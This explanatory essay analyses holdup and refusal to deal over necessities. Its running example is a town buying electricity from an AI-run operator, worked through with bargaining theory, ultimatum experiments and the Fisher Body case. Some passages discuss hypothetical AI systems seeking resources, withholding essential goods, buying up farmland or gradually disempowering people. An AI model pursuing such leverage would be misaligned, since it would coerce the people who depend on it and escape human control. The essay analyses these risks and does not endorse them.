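# Monopoly Holdup and Refusal to Deal over Essential Resources Controlled by AI

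## What does it mean to control something people cannot do without?

A monopoly over a necessity is sole control of a good that people cannot safely go without, such as electricity, drinking water, insulin or grain. Its holder can extract money or obedience without threatening violence, because other people need what the holder can withhold. Economists study this power under the headings of bargaining and holdup, competition lawyers under refusal to deal, and philosophers under coercion. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have discussed it as one way a few people, or AI systems themselves, might become dominant without a fight. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". They warn that an actor in control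 of AI infrastructure that governments and industries depend on could use that position to "dictate terms".

### A town and its electricity

Suppose a town buys its electricity each month from a single AI-run operator. A month's supply is worth $100,000 to the town, compared with having no electricity, and costs the operator $20,000 to produce. If they make no deal, the town can run its old generators, which would leave it $30,000 better off than having no electricity, after accounting for fuel and the inconvenience of rationing. The operator would produce nothing and earn nothing.

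Electricity is a *necessity*, a good whose loss would soon cause death, grave harm or the collapse of normal life. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* quotes a former energy executive as saying that grid failure is "not just the lights going out". The operator has a *monopoly* if nobody else can sell the town power. If the operator also has no other customer for its output, the market is a *bilateral monopoly*, with one seller and one buyer, neither of whom has an equally good alternative partner. Supply and demand do not set a single price in such a market. Darden School of Business' *Bargaining Under Bilateral Monopoly* describes a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, with limits that depend on what each side could do elsewhere.

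A party's *fallback* is what it gets if the two sides make no deal (bargaining theorists call this the disagreement payoff). The town's fallback is 30 and the operator's is 0. The *surplus* is the value a deal creates beyond the two fallbacks, and it is what the two sides bargain over. Supply yields 100 at a cost of 20, for a net value of 80. Subtracting the town's fallback of 30 leaves a surplus of 50. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash defined a bargaining situation as one in which two people can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". The economist Ariel Rubinstein and his co-authors point out that this definition covers nearly all human interaction.

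A *take-it-or-leave-it offer* is a final offer that the other side can only accept or reject. If the operator names a price of 65 and will not lower it, the town can accept and keep 35, or go back to its generators and get 30. Committing to the price is hard, because a town that expects a better offer tomorrow will wait for it.

*Holdup* is a demand for better terms after the other side has made an investment, or given up an alternative, that it cannot easily recover. Suppose the operator's power is cheap for some years and the town sells its generators for scrap. The town's fallback drops from 30 to 0. The operator now asks for 90, and the town pays, since keeping 10 is better than having no power. As Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) explains, the economist Oliver Williamson saw the same danger in any investment that is worth much less in other uses, because the other party can capture part of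 its value in later bargaining when the contract leaves terms open.

At a price of 90, both sides gain from the month's deal, but the town is 20 worse off than it was before it met the operator. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, centres an argument about humans and AI on this gap. Bargaining guarantees each side its fallback, but the fallback can be worse than what that side had before the two met. So an agreement can be peaceful and acceptable to both and still leave the weaker party worse off than if there had been no relationship. Whether a proposal makes someone better or worse off depends on the *baseline*, the situation it is compared with.

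A supplier has leverage over people who need its product only if it controls a chokepoint, and there is no chokepoint when there are several equal suppliers. People die without water within days, but a shop that sells bottled water has no hold over customers who have a tap at home. Mohseni proves a version of this for a model in which an AI must buy some input from one of several identical human groups. However badly the AI needs the input, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

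### Price, concessions, quality and refusal

Suppose the town and the operator have settled on a price of 40, which leaves the town with 60 and the operator with 20. The simplest way for the operator to use its position is to charge more. At a price of 65, the town keeps 35 and the operator gets 45. The increase transfers 25 from the town to the operator, but their combined gain is still 80.

A cut in quality can cost the town as much as a higher price, but it is a different kind of act. Suppose the contract fixes the price at 40 but is vague about maintenance. The operator neglects the lines, its costs fall from 20 to 10, and evening brownouts reduce the value of the supply from 100 to 75. The town again keeps 35, but the operator gains only 10 of the 25 the town loses, and the other 15 is lost to both. The operator still does it because the contract rules out a higher price and leaves maintenance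 to the operator. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), describing the economist Oliver Hart's work, explains that when a contract cannot cover every eventuality, the party with the right to decide the open points has more bargaining power. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed in 1997 that private contractors who run public services typically have too strong an incentive to cut costs at the expense of quality.

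The operator might also keep the price the same and ask for something other than money: a piece of town land, the council's votes on a planning dispute, or the legal power to disconnect households without notice. Such concessions can last beyond the month in which the town makes them. If the town signs away its right to run generators, it loses its fallback and has a weaker position in every later negotiation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, draws on models of how a dominant state coordinates threats across many economic relationships to extract concessions. It also takes up the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that a firm that dominates its market has both the means and a good reason to seek political influence, so each kind of power strengthens the other. Reddy, in an essay comparing AI with Britain's old telegraph cables, sees a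 similar risk for countries that come to rely on foreign AI models, since the supplier could make access depend on regulatory or geopolitical alignment.

Complete refusal leaves the town with 30 and the operator with 0, and the whole surplus of 50 is lost. An operator that cares only about money will therefore threaten refusal more readily than carry it out.

The legal term *refusal to deal* is broader than that, covering both an outright refusal to supply and an offer whose terms or quality no buyer could accept. Most of the competition agencies that answered a survey for the International Competition Network's *Report on the Analysis of Refusal to Deal with a Rival* (2010) recognise the second kind, called a "constructive" refusal, and give extremely high prices and degraded service as examples. In the town's case, a price of 65 is high but acceptable. A price of 75 amounts to a refusal,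 because it leaves the town with 25, less than its generators give it. The agencies are mostly concerned with refusals to rival firms that need an input, though several, including Ireland's and Bulgaria's, also cover refusals to customers. They treat separately cases where a supplier will deal only if the other side accepts limits on its own conduct, such as buying from nobody else.

### The owner of an AI system, or the system itself

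"The operator" can mean either a company or state that owns AI systems and uses them to run the plant, or an AI system that pursues its own goals and decides for itself whether to supply power. A rough test of which one is in control is whether the town would still have electricity if the company's board ordered the plant to keep supplying it but the AI's own goals favoured stopping.

At present people pass that test fairly easily, and an operator that an AI controls in its own right remains hypothetical. Power generators use AI to bid into electricity markets and help operate plants, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). Duke Energy, one of the largest American utilities, uses AI agents to prepare studies of new grid connections, but a Duke director says in T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*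 that its engineers "make all final engineering decisions".

Formal authority over an AI system is worth less, though, to people who cannot tell what the system has been doing. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The headline of Walton (2026), *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, identifies dependence itself as the risk.

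Much of the reasoning about the town holds for either controller. The town's fallback is 30 in both cases, and scrapping the generators weakens it just as much. Mohseni treats humans and AI as bargaining parties, assuming only that their preferences can differ, that each can affect what the other gets, and that the split depends on what each would have if cooperation stopped. An AI's "preferences" here are a summary of what the system reliably does, not a claim about its inner states. If AI remains a tool, the people who control it become the second party in the model, and the question is how far they care about everyone else rather than how far the AI cares about humans.

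Unlike ordinary monopolists, owners who run a plant with AI do not need engineers to throw the switch. This matters to the town because engineers can refuse. Stead and Hobbs observe that heads of state and of companies have historically depended on coalitions of senior people who could challenge them, and that loyal AI systems could replace those coalitions.

The two cases differ in motive. We can assume that a company wants more money, but the claim that an AI system wants more of anything needs an argument. The usual one is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that an AI will probably do better at whatever final goal it has with more resources, so it is likely to adopt acquiring them as a subgoal. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives the example of an AI meant to clean a factory, which is far more likely to succeed if it can amass the necessary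 inputs. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the argument applies only if some part of the AI's motivation is focused on causing certain outcomes in the world. An AI that merely applies the tariff its owners wrote, and has no goal that the town's land or money would advance, does not meet this condition, so the town need worry only about the owners.

Mohseni argues that once an AI no longer depends on humans, it would have to be almost perfectly aligned with them before they could expect to end up no worse off than before AI. This stronger conclusion holds only if the AI's goals are *insatiable*, which means roughly that as the AI grows more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth ever more to it relative to what humans would get from the same unit. An AI that wants a fixed amount of electricity to finish some project does not have insatiable goals. It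 might bargain hard with the town until it had enough and then want nothing more from it.

A controller may also refuse to sell because it has its own use for the good. The town will never pay more than 70, because above that price it would do better to use its own generators. If the operator can put the same electricity to a use worth more than 70 to itself, no price suits both sides, and refusal is its best option. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith, who is hopeful about human jobs in an age of AI, allows for such a case: if more energy means more computing, starving humans to make more AI could be advantageous. A company with a large data centre could be in the same position, so the argument depends on a rival use for the power, which need not come from an AI's own goals.

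### How control could pass by consent

This matters for AI dominance because people can hand over control of a necessity through contracts that each had good reason to sign. The town sells its generators because the operator's power is cheaper, and the next town does the same. Each considers its own bill, but not that a region without generators has nothing left to bargain with. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a loss of control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", until people can no longer disentangle essential infrastructure from AI without risking collapse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes local, often rational delegations that accumulate across a society. People need not feel poorer as this happens. In one scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they keep their wealth and purchasing power while their part in economic decisions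 shrinks. Dependence alone is not dominance, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of regaining it, which excludes a town that can buy new generators within the year.

### Ability, motive and coercion

Arguments about this danger tend to mix three claims, though someone can accept any one of them while doubting the others. One is that the controller could withhold the good for longer than people can do without it. For example, a plant's operator has much less power than its contract suggests if the town's own engineers can enter and restart the plant.

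An operator that could charge 65 may have no motive to do so, because its owners want the town's goodwill, a regulator would fine it, or the AI that runs it has no use for the money. Evidence that an AI could control a power grid therefore doesn't show what it would ask for.

The last question is whether using such power would be coercion or only a hard bargain. At 65 the town is 5 better off than with its generators, and nobody has interfered with its property. In an online debate about AI takeover, one participant objected mainly to AIs that seize power suddenly, by unlawful or violent means, and much less to AIs that gain it gradually through legal rights and voluntary trade. A commenter, loic 2, replied with a case in which AIs buy up farmland and put it to other uses. They break no law and attack no one, but within months or years large numbers of people can no longer provide for themselves.

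## How is a price settled when neither side can go elsewhere?

As long as the town keeps its old generators, the possible prices range from 20, the operator's cost, to 70, the most the town would pay (prices are in thousands of dollars). There are no rival operators to push the price down towards 20, or other towns competing for the same supply to bid it up towards 70.

Each side has to guess what the other will accept, but these guesses don't determine a price. Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that at any price in the range both would accept, at least one side would have conceded more rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it, so "there is no resting place." People still reach agreements, and economists have tried to work out which prices they settle on.

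### Equal gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two highly rational people should expect from a bargain if they are equally skilled and each knows exactly what the other wants. He set out conditions for a reasonable answer. The two should never settle on a deal when another would give both more. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change their choice, and neither should changing the units used to measure either person's satisfaction. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal.

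At a price of p, the town gains 70 − p compared with running its generators, and the operator gains p − 20. Nash's rule therefore picks the price that maximises

(70 − p) × (p − 20).

At a price of 65, the town gains 5 and the seller gains 45, and the product of their gains is 225. At 45, each side gains 25 and the product reaches its maximum of 625. Once the town has sold its generators and its fallback is 0, the product becomes (100 − p) × (p − 20), which is highest at a price of 60, so the town pays 15 more every month for the same electricity.

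The rule also covers deals without money. In one of Nash's examples, two people barter, and one gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. In principle, the same method would apply to an operator that wants a piece of town land, if we knew how much each side valued it.

The two sides gain equal amounts of money only if the value of an extra dollar to each side barely depends on how many it already has. That is doubtful for a buyer of necessities. A town that keeps only 10 after paying for electricity might have to close its clinic, while the difference between keeping 60 and keeping 70 might be some new street lamps. If the town's satisfaction rises with the square root of what it keeps, the price that maximizes the product without generators is about 73 instead of 60. Even a small share does the town a great deal of good, so it settles for less, and its need raises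 the price even though the rule treats both sides as equally skilled.

Nash's conditions describe the agreement but not how the two sides reach it. In a model by Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness makes the talks more likely to collapse. The side with the bigger share would lose more in a collapse, so it has less reason to be tough, and this leads to an even split.

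### The side that can wait

Time matters in the town's case because the town needs electricity tonight, while the operator may be able to do without the town's money for months. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. After each proposal, the other player either accepts it, which ends the game, or rejects it and makes the next proposal. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, credits the model to both Rubinstein and Ståhl (1977).

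In the best-known version, both players lose by waiting because a gain is worth less to them the later it comes. Let a be the fraction of its value that a gain keeps for the operator when it arrives one round later, and b the same fraction for the town. The town will accept an offer that is at least as good as what it could get by rejecting it and making the next offer itself, allowing for the delay. The operator has no reason to offer more than that. The town reasons in the same way when its turn comes, and only one pair of offers fits both calculations. If the operator goes first, its share of the surplus is

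(1 − b) / (1 − ab).

If both sides are patient, with a and b at 0.99, the operator gets just over half of the surplus of 50, and the price is a little above 45, almost the same as under Nash's rule. If b falls to 0.9 because each round of talks uses up fuel that the town needs for its hospital, the operator's share rises to 92 percent and the price to about 66. Making the first offer would hardly help the town, since the operator would still get 91 percent.

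Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed sum with each round of delay. If the player who makes the first offer loses less per round than the other, that player gets everything being divided. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so an operator losing 4 a day would do as well against a town losing 5 as against one losing 50.

People in laboratories do not bargain this precisely. *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) describes an early two-round test in which rejecting the first offer cut the sum being divided to a quarter. The experimenters thought the theory predicted behaviour reasonably well once players had had a little practice. Most later experiments contradicted this, as players hardly ever behaved as if they reasoned backwards from the last round and cared only about their own money. The figure of 66 is therefore not a reliable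 forecast, and the model is more useful for explaining why a buyer who cannot wait is in a weak position even when the seller has no other customer.

### A second customer for the same power

Now suppose a data centre offers the operator 50 for the month's power. The operator can make a profit of 30 without the town, so it will no longer sell to the town for less than 50. If the town has no generators, the price can be anywhere from 50 to 100, and an equal split of the surplus gives a price of 75. The table shows how the two fallbacks combine.

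| Town's generators | Data centre offers | Range of possible prices | Price with an equal split | Operator's best final offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Nothing | 20 to 70 | 45 | 70 |
| Sold | Nothing | 20 to 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Kept | 50 | 50 to 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Sold | 50 | 50 to 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Sold | More than 100 | None | No deal | No deal |

The price of 75 assumes that the operator can sell to the data centre month by month while it negotiates with the town. If the data centre wanted a long contract that would end those negotiations for good, the operator's threat to sign it would be weaker. An operator that could get 60 from the town has no reason to accept 50 from the data centre, so the town could ignore the threat.

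Once the data centre offers more than 100, the town gets no power. No price suits both sides, just as when the operator wants the power for itself, and the operator can refuse the town without any ill will. The people in the town may need electricity far more than the data centre does, but the operator compares what each customer will pay. A poor town that could raise only 40 would lose its supply to a data centre offering 50.

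The example treats the month's power as a single block, which makes the result harsher than it would often be. Electricity for the water pumps and the hospital is worth much more per unit than electricity for heating swimming pools. If the operator can divide the supply, the town might outbid the data centre for the small part it needs most and go without the rest.

### Making a final offer stick

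If the town believes an offer is final, the operator does not have to split the surplus. It can ask for 70, or for 100 once the generators are gone. But the town has reason to wait for a better offer, because an operator that wants money would rather accept 60 than earn nothing.

Schelling argues that a bargainer can gain by giving up the ability to concede. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet, the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

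The operator could similarly agree with its lenders to pay a fine if it sells below 70, or send a negotiator who has no authority to go lower. An AI system running on a fixed tariff would serve as that negotiator if the owners could show that they could not change the tariff before winter. An operator that supplies many towns could also argue that a discount for one would oblige it to give all of them the same discount. Schelling says negotiators everywhere use this defence.

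Such commitments can sometimes be undone. The town might pay the lenders to waive the fine, a weakness Schelling recognised in most contractual commitments. The town can also commit itself, for example through a council vote that forbids paying more than 40. If each side binds itself before learning what the other has done, there is no sale, although both would have gained from one.

Schelling's paradox is that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". If state law stops the town from spending more than 50 on electricity, and the operator knows it, the operator will sell at 50, because a profit of 30 is better than nothing. The limit protects the town only while the operator has no other customer. If a data centre offers 55, the law stops the town from matching the offer, and the town loses its electricity.

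If a town cannot wait for a better offer, the operator doesn't need to commit to a final one. *Reserve time* is how long people can manage on stocks and substitutes once supply stops. Suppose the town has no generators, its batteries will last two days, and the operator takes three days to answer a counter-offer. The current offer is then final, whatever the operator intends, because a better one would come too late. Time pressure can also work against the operator. An operator with a loan payment due on Friday may accept a lower price than it would have accepted a week earlier.

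### When neither side knows the other's limit

So far we have assumed that each side knows what the deal is worth to the other. In practice the operator may not know whether the town's generators still run, and the town may not know what the data centre has offered. Each side then has a reason to mislead the other. A town that would pay up to 70 does better if the operator believes its limit is 60.

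Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that private information can prevent a deal that both sides would have wanted. They considered a seller and a buyer who each know their own valuation of an object but only the probabilities of the other's. If the two ranges of possible valuations overlap, no bargaining procedure produces a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more, unless it receives an outside subsidy or forces someone to take part at an expected loss. The gains from trade are too small to reward both sides for being honest about their valuations.

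In their worked example, rescaled here to run from 0 to 100, each side's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range. Even the best possible procedure leads to a sale only if the buyer's valuation is at least 25 higher than the seller's. In one such procedure, both sides name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. Suppose the operator could get 50 elsewhere and the town would pay up to 70. The operator asks for more than its valuation, about 58, and the town bids less than its own, 55. No sale takes place, although one would have created a surplus of 20. Across all possible valuations, 7 in every 16 sales that would have benefited both sides fail, but these are the sales with the smallest gains, and together they account for only about 16 percent of the total possible gains.

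The theorem applies only when the seller's possible costs overlap with the buyer's possible valuations, and with a necessity they may not. If everybody knows that power costs the operator between 10 and 30 and that the town would pay at least 60, a fixed price of 45 always works and neither side has to reveal anything. The overlap returns when the operator may have a secret offer from a data centre. The theorem also assumes that neither side's valuation depends on its wealth or how much risk it can bear. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade becomes possible if such effects are large enough, as they might well be for a household that spends half its income on electricity.

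An operator that can make a final offer may lose the sale even when its cost is below anything the town might be willing to pay. Suppose it does not know whether the town's generators work. The town would accept a price of 70 either way, which earns the operator 50. A price of 100 earns it 80 if the generators are broken and nothing if they work. Asking for 100 therefore earns more on average if the operator thinks the chance that they are broken is above 62.5 percent. If the generators turn out to work, the town uses them instead, and the two sides together lose a surplus of 50. The town could try to prevent this by inviting the operator to inspect the generators, but a town with broken generators would rather not allow an inspection.

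### Do people accept unfair final offers?

A town that cared only about money would accept any price below 70. Economists have tested whether people behave this way since 1982, when Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first *ultimatum game* experiment. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money. The other can accept, or reject the proposal and leave both with nothing. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) describes the game as a simplified version of situations such as a monopolist setting a price.

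According to Güth and Kocher, proposers on average offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders almost always accept such offers. Acceptance soon falls towards zero once offers drop below 20 percent. If the town behaved like these players, it would usually refuse a price much above 60, because that would leave it less than a fifth of the surplus of 50. The operator would earn most by asking between 45 and 50. Players tolerate a less equal division when the proposer seems to have earned the advantage. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles and proposers paid about twice as much for theirs, offers fell to around a third. An operator that paid for its own power plant might expect similar tolerance.

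Willingness to reject low offers varies a good deal from place to place. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30 percent. Henrich and Henrich's *Fairness Without Punishment* reports that most people in two Fijian villages accepted even an offer of nothing.

Most of these games are played for small sums, so a responder who turns down a dollar to punish a greedy stranger gives up little. In Indonesia, the economist Lisa Cameron raised the stake to three times what an average participant spent in a month. In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, she reports that responders became more willing to accept a given percentage, while proposers hardly changed their offers. Because proposers made few low offers, the experiment provides little evidence of how often responders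 would reject them at high stakes.

Andersen and colleagues designed their experiment to fill this gap. They ran it in villages in Northeast India, with stakes of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, or roughly $0.41 to $410. The largest stake was about a year's income. The experimenters set up the game to nudge proposers towards unfair offers, so that responders would face enough of them. As the stake rose, proposers offered a smaller percentage of it but more rupees. A blog summary of the study, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), reports that responders rejected more than a quarter of the offers at 2,000 rupees, about a month's income, and one offer in 24 at 20,000 rupees.

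Responders thus became much more willing to accept where the offers were least generous. Andersen and colleagues' main result is that people are less likely to reject the same percentage when more money is at stake. However, the figure for the largest stake rests on only 24 games. If the true rejection rate were 15 percent, that many games would still produce at most one rejection about one time in ten. Novakova and Flegr (2013), in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth*, also found that people accept smaller shares as the stakes rise, but they doubt that any sum would eliminate concern for fairness.

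### When the stake is survival

Experimenters could not put survival at stake, so any conclusion about it is an extrapolation. The Indian results suggest that nearly everyone would accept. The villagers also had less to lose than the town, because rejecting an offer left them no poorer, whereas the town would lose electricity it already relies on.

Unlike the villagers, who played only once, the town buys power every month. Refusing a bad offer in January could bring a better one in February, so the town has a reason to refuse besides fairness. But it has to get through January first, which the operator knows it can do if it has working generators.

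The proposers' behaviour matters as much as the responders'. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants and found that stake size had almost no effect on offers in the ultimatum game. One explanation they consider is that proposers have more to lose from a rejection when the stake is large. An operator that knows the town cannot refuse does not face that risk.

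An operator facing a town without generators is closer to the proposer in the *dictator game*, where the other player cannot reject the offer. Larney and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which 36 percent of dictators gave nothing and the average gift was 28 percent of the stake. In their own data, dictators give a slightly smaller share when the stake is larger. If the operator treated the town as the average dictator treats a stranger, it would charge about 77. If it acted like the dictators who gave nothing, it would charge 100. Those dictators were people, mostly dividing money an experimenter had just given them, and a company's board or an AI system may not be as generous.

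## How does dependence let a supplier change the terms later?

The town's bargaining position is weakest once its generators are gone, but it may have had a good reason to give them up, usually an attractive offer from the operator. Even if the operator made that offer sincerely, it may later charge a price that the town would have refused at the start.

### From a good offer to a bad price

Suppose that joining the AI-run grid requires new lines and a substation, which must be built where the town's generators now stand. The town pays for the work with a loan that costs it 20 a month (in thousands of dollars, as before), whether or not it takes any power. The power still has a net value of 80 a month, so the town and the operator share 60 after the loan repayment. If the town stays out, it gets 30 from its generators and the operator gets nothing, so joining adds 30 a month. A price of 35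 splits that gain equally, leaving the town with 45 and the operator with 15.

The two sides sign a contract at 35. It is an *incomplete contract*, one that leaves open some matters that will affect what each side gets. Neither side can foresee fuel costs or the town's needs ten years ahead, so the contract sets the price for one year and promises a "reasonable" price after that. The town then borrows the money, builds the lines and scraps the generators. The lines run only to this operator's plant, so they are a *relationship-specific investment*, which is spending that is worth much less outside one trading relationship.

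When the year is up, the operator asks for a new price. The town owes the lender 20 a month whatever happens, so the loan no longer affects the bargaining. The two sides now divide the full 80, and another equal split sets the price at 60. After paying the lender, the town keeps 20.

At the old price, the lines brought the town 65 a month before loan payments. Economists call this the *quasi-rent*, the part of an investment's return that its owner would lose by switching to the next-best partner. The current partner can therefore try to capture it. The town has no other partner to switch to, so the whole 65 is at risk. The operator captures 25 of it through an equal split, and could capture nearly all of it if the town believed its offer was final.

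A town that expects this compares 20 with the 30 it gets from its generators, and stays out. Nobody has cheated the town, but the extra 30 a month is never produced, and the operator loses the 15 it would have earned. This is *underinvestment*, in which people avoid worthwhile spending because they expect someone else to take too much of the return. The operator therefore also has a reason to want binding limits on its own power to change the terms later.

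A town that did not foresee the new price would now prefer the old 30 to its present 20, but refusing to pay would leave it with no electricity and a loan to repay. *Replacement time* is how long it takes to restore supply from another source. If new generators take a year to arrive and the town's batteries last two days, the operator can be fairly sure that the town will pay.

### Why competition at the start does not help

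The town might have had ten operators bidding for its business before it signed. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) point out in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* that this competition gives no protection afterwards, since an installed asset may be too expensive to move. They credit Williamson with identifying the danger of "ex post small numbers opportunism", in which many possible partners before the deal become few after it.

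Their own contribution was a way to measure what is at risk. They imagine a publisher who rents a printing press for $5,500 a day. The owner spends $1,500 a day running the press and $4,000 a day covering its purchase, and so just breaks even. If the press were moved elsewhere, it would earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day, which is $3,000 less than the owner now receives after running costs. That $3,000 is the quasi-rent. But a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500 for the press where it stands, so the first publisher can force the rent down by no more than $2,000. The press owner can likewise force the price up when a newspaper has to print tonight, perhaps by claiming breakdowns or high maintenance costs, which are hard to disprove.

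Klein and his co-authors predicted that the more quasi-rent is at stake, the more likely it is that one party will own both assets. They noted that newspaper publishers generally own their presses while book publishers generally do not, since a book publisher can wait for another printer. By that reasoning, a town that cannot wait for electricity should have an especially strong reason to own its power plant.

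Their prediction left unclear why a supplier who cheats as an independent company should stop cheating after becoming an employee. Grossman and Hart (1986) addressed this in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* by arguing that an owner acquires the *residual rights of control*, the right to decide everything about an asset that the contract has not assigned to somebody else. If a publisher wants a second print run that the contract never mentioned, whoever owns the press decides whether it happens, and can charge for agreeing.

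On this view, a change of owner shifts bargaining power between the two sides without making anyone less selfish, so the side that gains control has more reason to invest and the other has less. Grossman and Hart assume that the two sides always reach a sensible deal in the end, so the second print run does take place. The waste comes earlier, when people decide not to invest, as when the town stays off the grid.

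Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the argument to employees, showing that who owns an asset can determine which skills the people around it learn. They treat ownership as the power to keep others from using an asset. In their example, a chef on a luxury yacht can learn a cuisine at a cost of 100, which would be worth 240 to the yacht's only customer, a tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to share the gain with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal split gives the chef 80, which is less than the cost, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef doesn't need that particular skipper, so the chef splits the gain only with the tycoon, gets 120, and learns the cuisine.

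### Coal contracts

Coal mines and power stations provide good evidence because some depend on each other far more than others do. A power station built beside one mine, with boilers designed for that mine's coal, is in much the same position as the town. In *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, Joskow (1987) studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. He found strong support for the view that buyers and sellers sign up to longer commitments when relationship-specific investments matter more to the deal.

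We would expect this pattern if companies fear holdup, but it does not prove that the investments cause the long contracts. A utility might build beside a mine because it already has a supplier it intends to keep. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed this problem by studying how American utilities bought coal around the Clean Air Act Amendment of 1990. The utilities did not choose the change in the law, so it provides a better test of cause and effect, and the results again broadly supported the theory.

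Companies also sign long contracts for reasons other than fear of holdup. *Research shows risk aversion determines coal contracting behavior of US power plants* reports work by Jha, who found that plants facing less predictable coal prices sign longer contracts and pay more for their coal. Jha concluded that both risk aversion and specific investments matter. This evidence is much more useful for understanding how companies guard against holdup than for estimating how often it happens to companies that don't.

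### The dispute over Fisher Body

Economists have usually cited Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors (GM), as an example of an actual holdup. Klein and his co-authors tell the story as follows. In 1919 GM agreed to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. This protected Fisher, because GM could not threaten to buy elsewhere once Fisher had built specialised plant. To protect GM in turn, the contract fixed the price at Fisher's costs, excluding interest on its capital, plus 17.6 percent. Demand for closed cars then rose far faster than expected. GM thought it was paying too much, Fisher refused to build plants next to GM's factories, and in 1926 GM bought the part of Fisher that it did not already own.

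According to *The holdup game* (2020), Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article began this line of research, recalled that the Fisher Body example had "excited little interest" until he commented on it at a conference in 1987. He later decided that the story was wrong. *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase, 2000) lists body plants that Fisher opened between 1922 and 1925 close to GM factories in Michigan, Missouri, California and elsewhere. Coase thought it "ludicrous" that the Fisher brothers would have injured GM while holding some of its most senior posts. He also described A. O. Smith, which made car frames with machinery largely specific to GM and worked well with the company for decades without a merger.

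Klein (2000), in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, agrees that the contract worked well until 1924 and places the holdup in 1925, when GM's output jumped by 42 percent. GM wanted Fisher to make Buick bodies in Flint, beside the Buick factory. Fisher kept making them 57 miles away in Detroit and could add its 17.6 percent markup to the extra labour and transport costs. Coase accepts that the companies disagreed about Flint, but thinks Fisher had ordinary reasons to prefer Detroit, where it could supply its other customers more cheaply. Klein concedes that a new plant in Flint would have exposed Fisher to holdup by GM when the contract ran out four years later.

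Other historians of the case side with Coase on the main point. Freeland (2000) argues in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* that GM bought Fisher largely because it feared the brothers were about to leave. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, found trust where Ben Klein saw opportunism. According to Truth on the Market's *Klein v. Coase III* (2007), Coase was alleging by 2006 that Klein had made up the story to fit the theory. Klein answered with a paper, quoted in Peter Klein's *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007), that dated the holdup to 1922. The new date makes the case harder to rely on, because it falls in the middle of the years when Ben Klein had said the contract worked well.

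The Flint dispute was real, but it is weak evidence that holdup causes mergers, because it concerned one plant and each company had something to fear from the other. Coase's more general claim is more relevant to the town: companies can usually manage the danger by contract. A. O. Smith's relationship with GM is an encouraging example, although a month without frames is easier for a car company to survive than a month without electricity is for a hospital.

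### What each remedy changes

The table shows what happens when the two sides renegotiate after the town has joined, assuming they split any surplus equally.

| Arrangement | What it changes | Price | What the town keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 60 | 20 |
| Long contract that a court will enforce | The price itself | 35 | 45 |
| Town keeps its generators in working order | Town's fallback, from 0 to 30 | 45 | 35, less upkeep |
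| Second operator that can supply power at 30 | The most the first operator can charge | 30 at most | At least 50, less the cost of a second connection |
| Operator pays the town 25 for any month without supply | Town's fallback, from 0 to 25, and the operator's, from 0 to −25 | 35 | 45 |
| Town owns the plant and could hire a less skilled crew | Town's fallback, from 0 to 60 | 30 | 50, less the cost of the plant |

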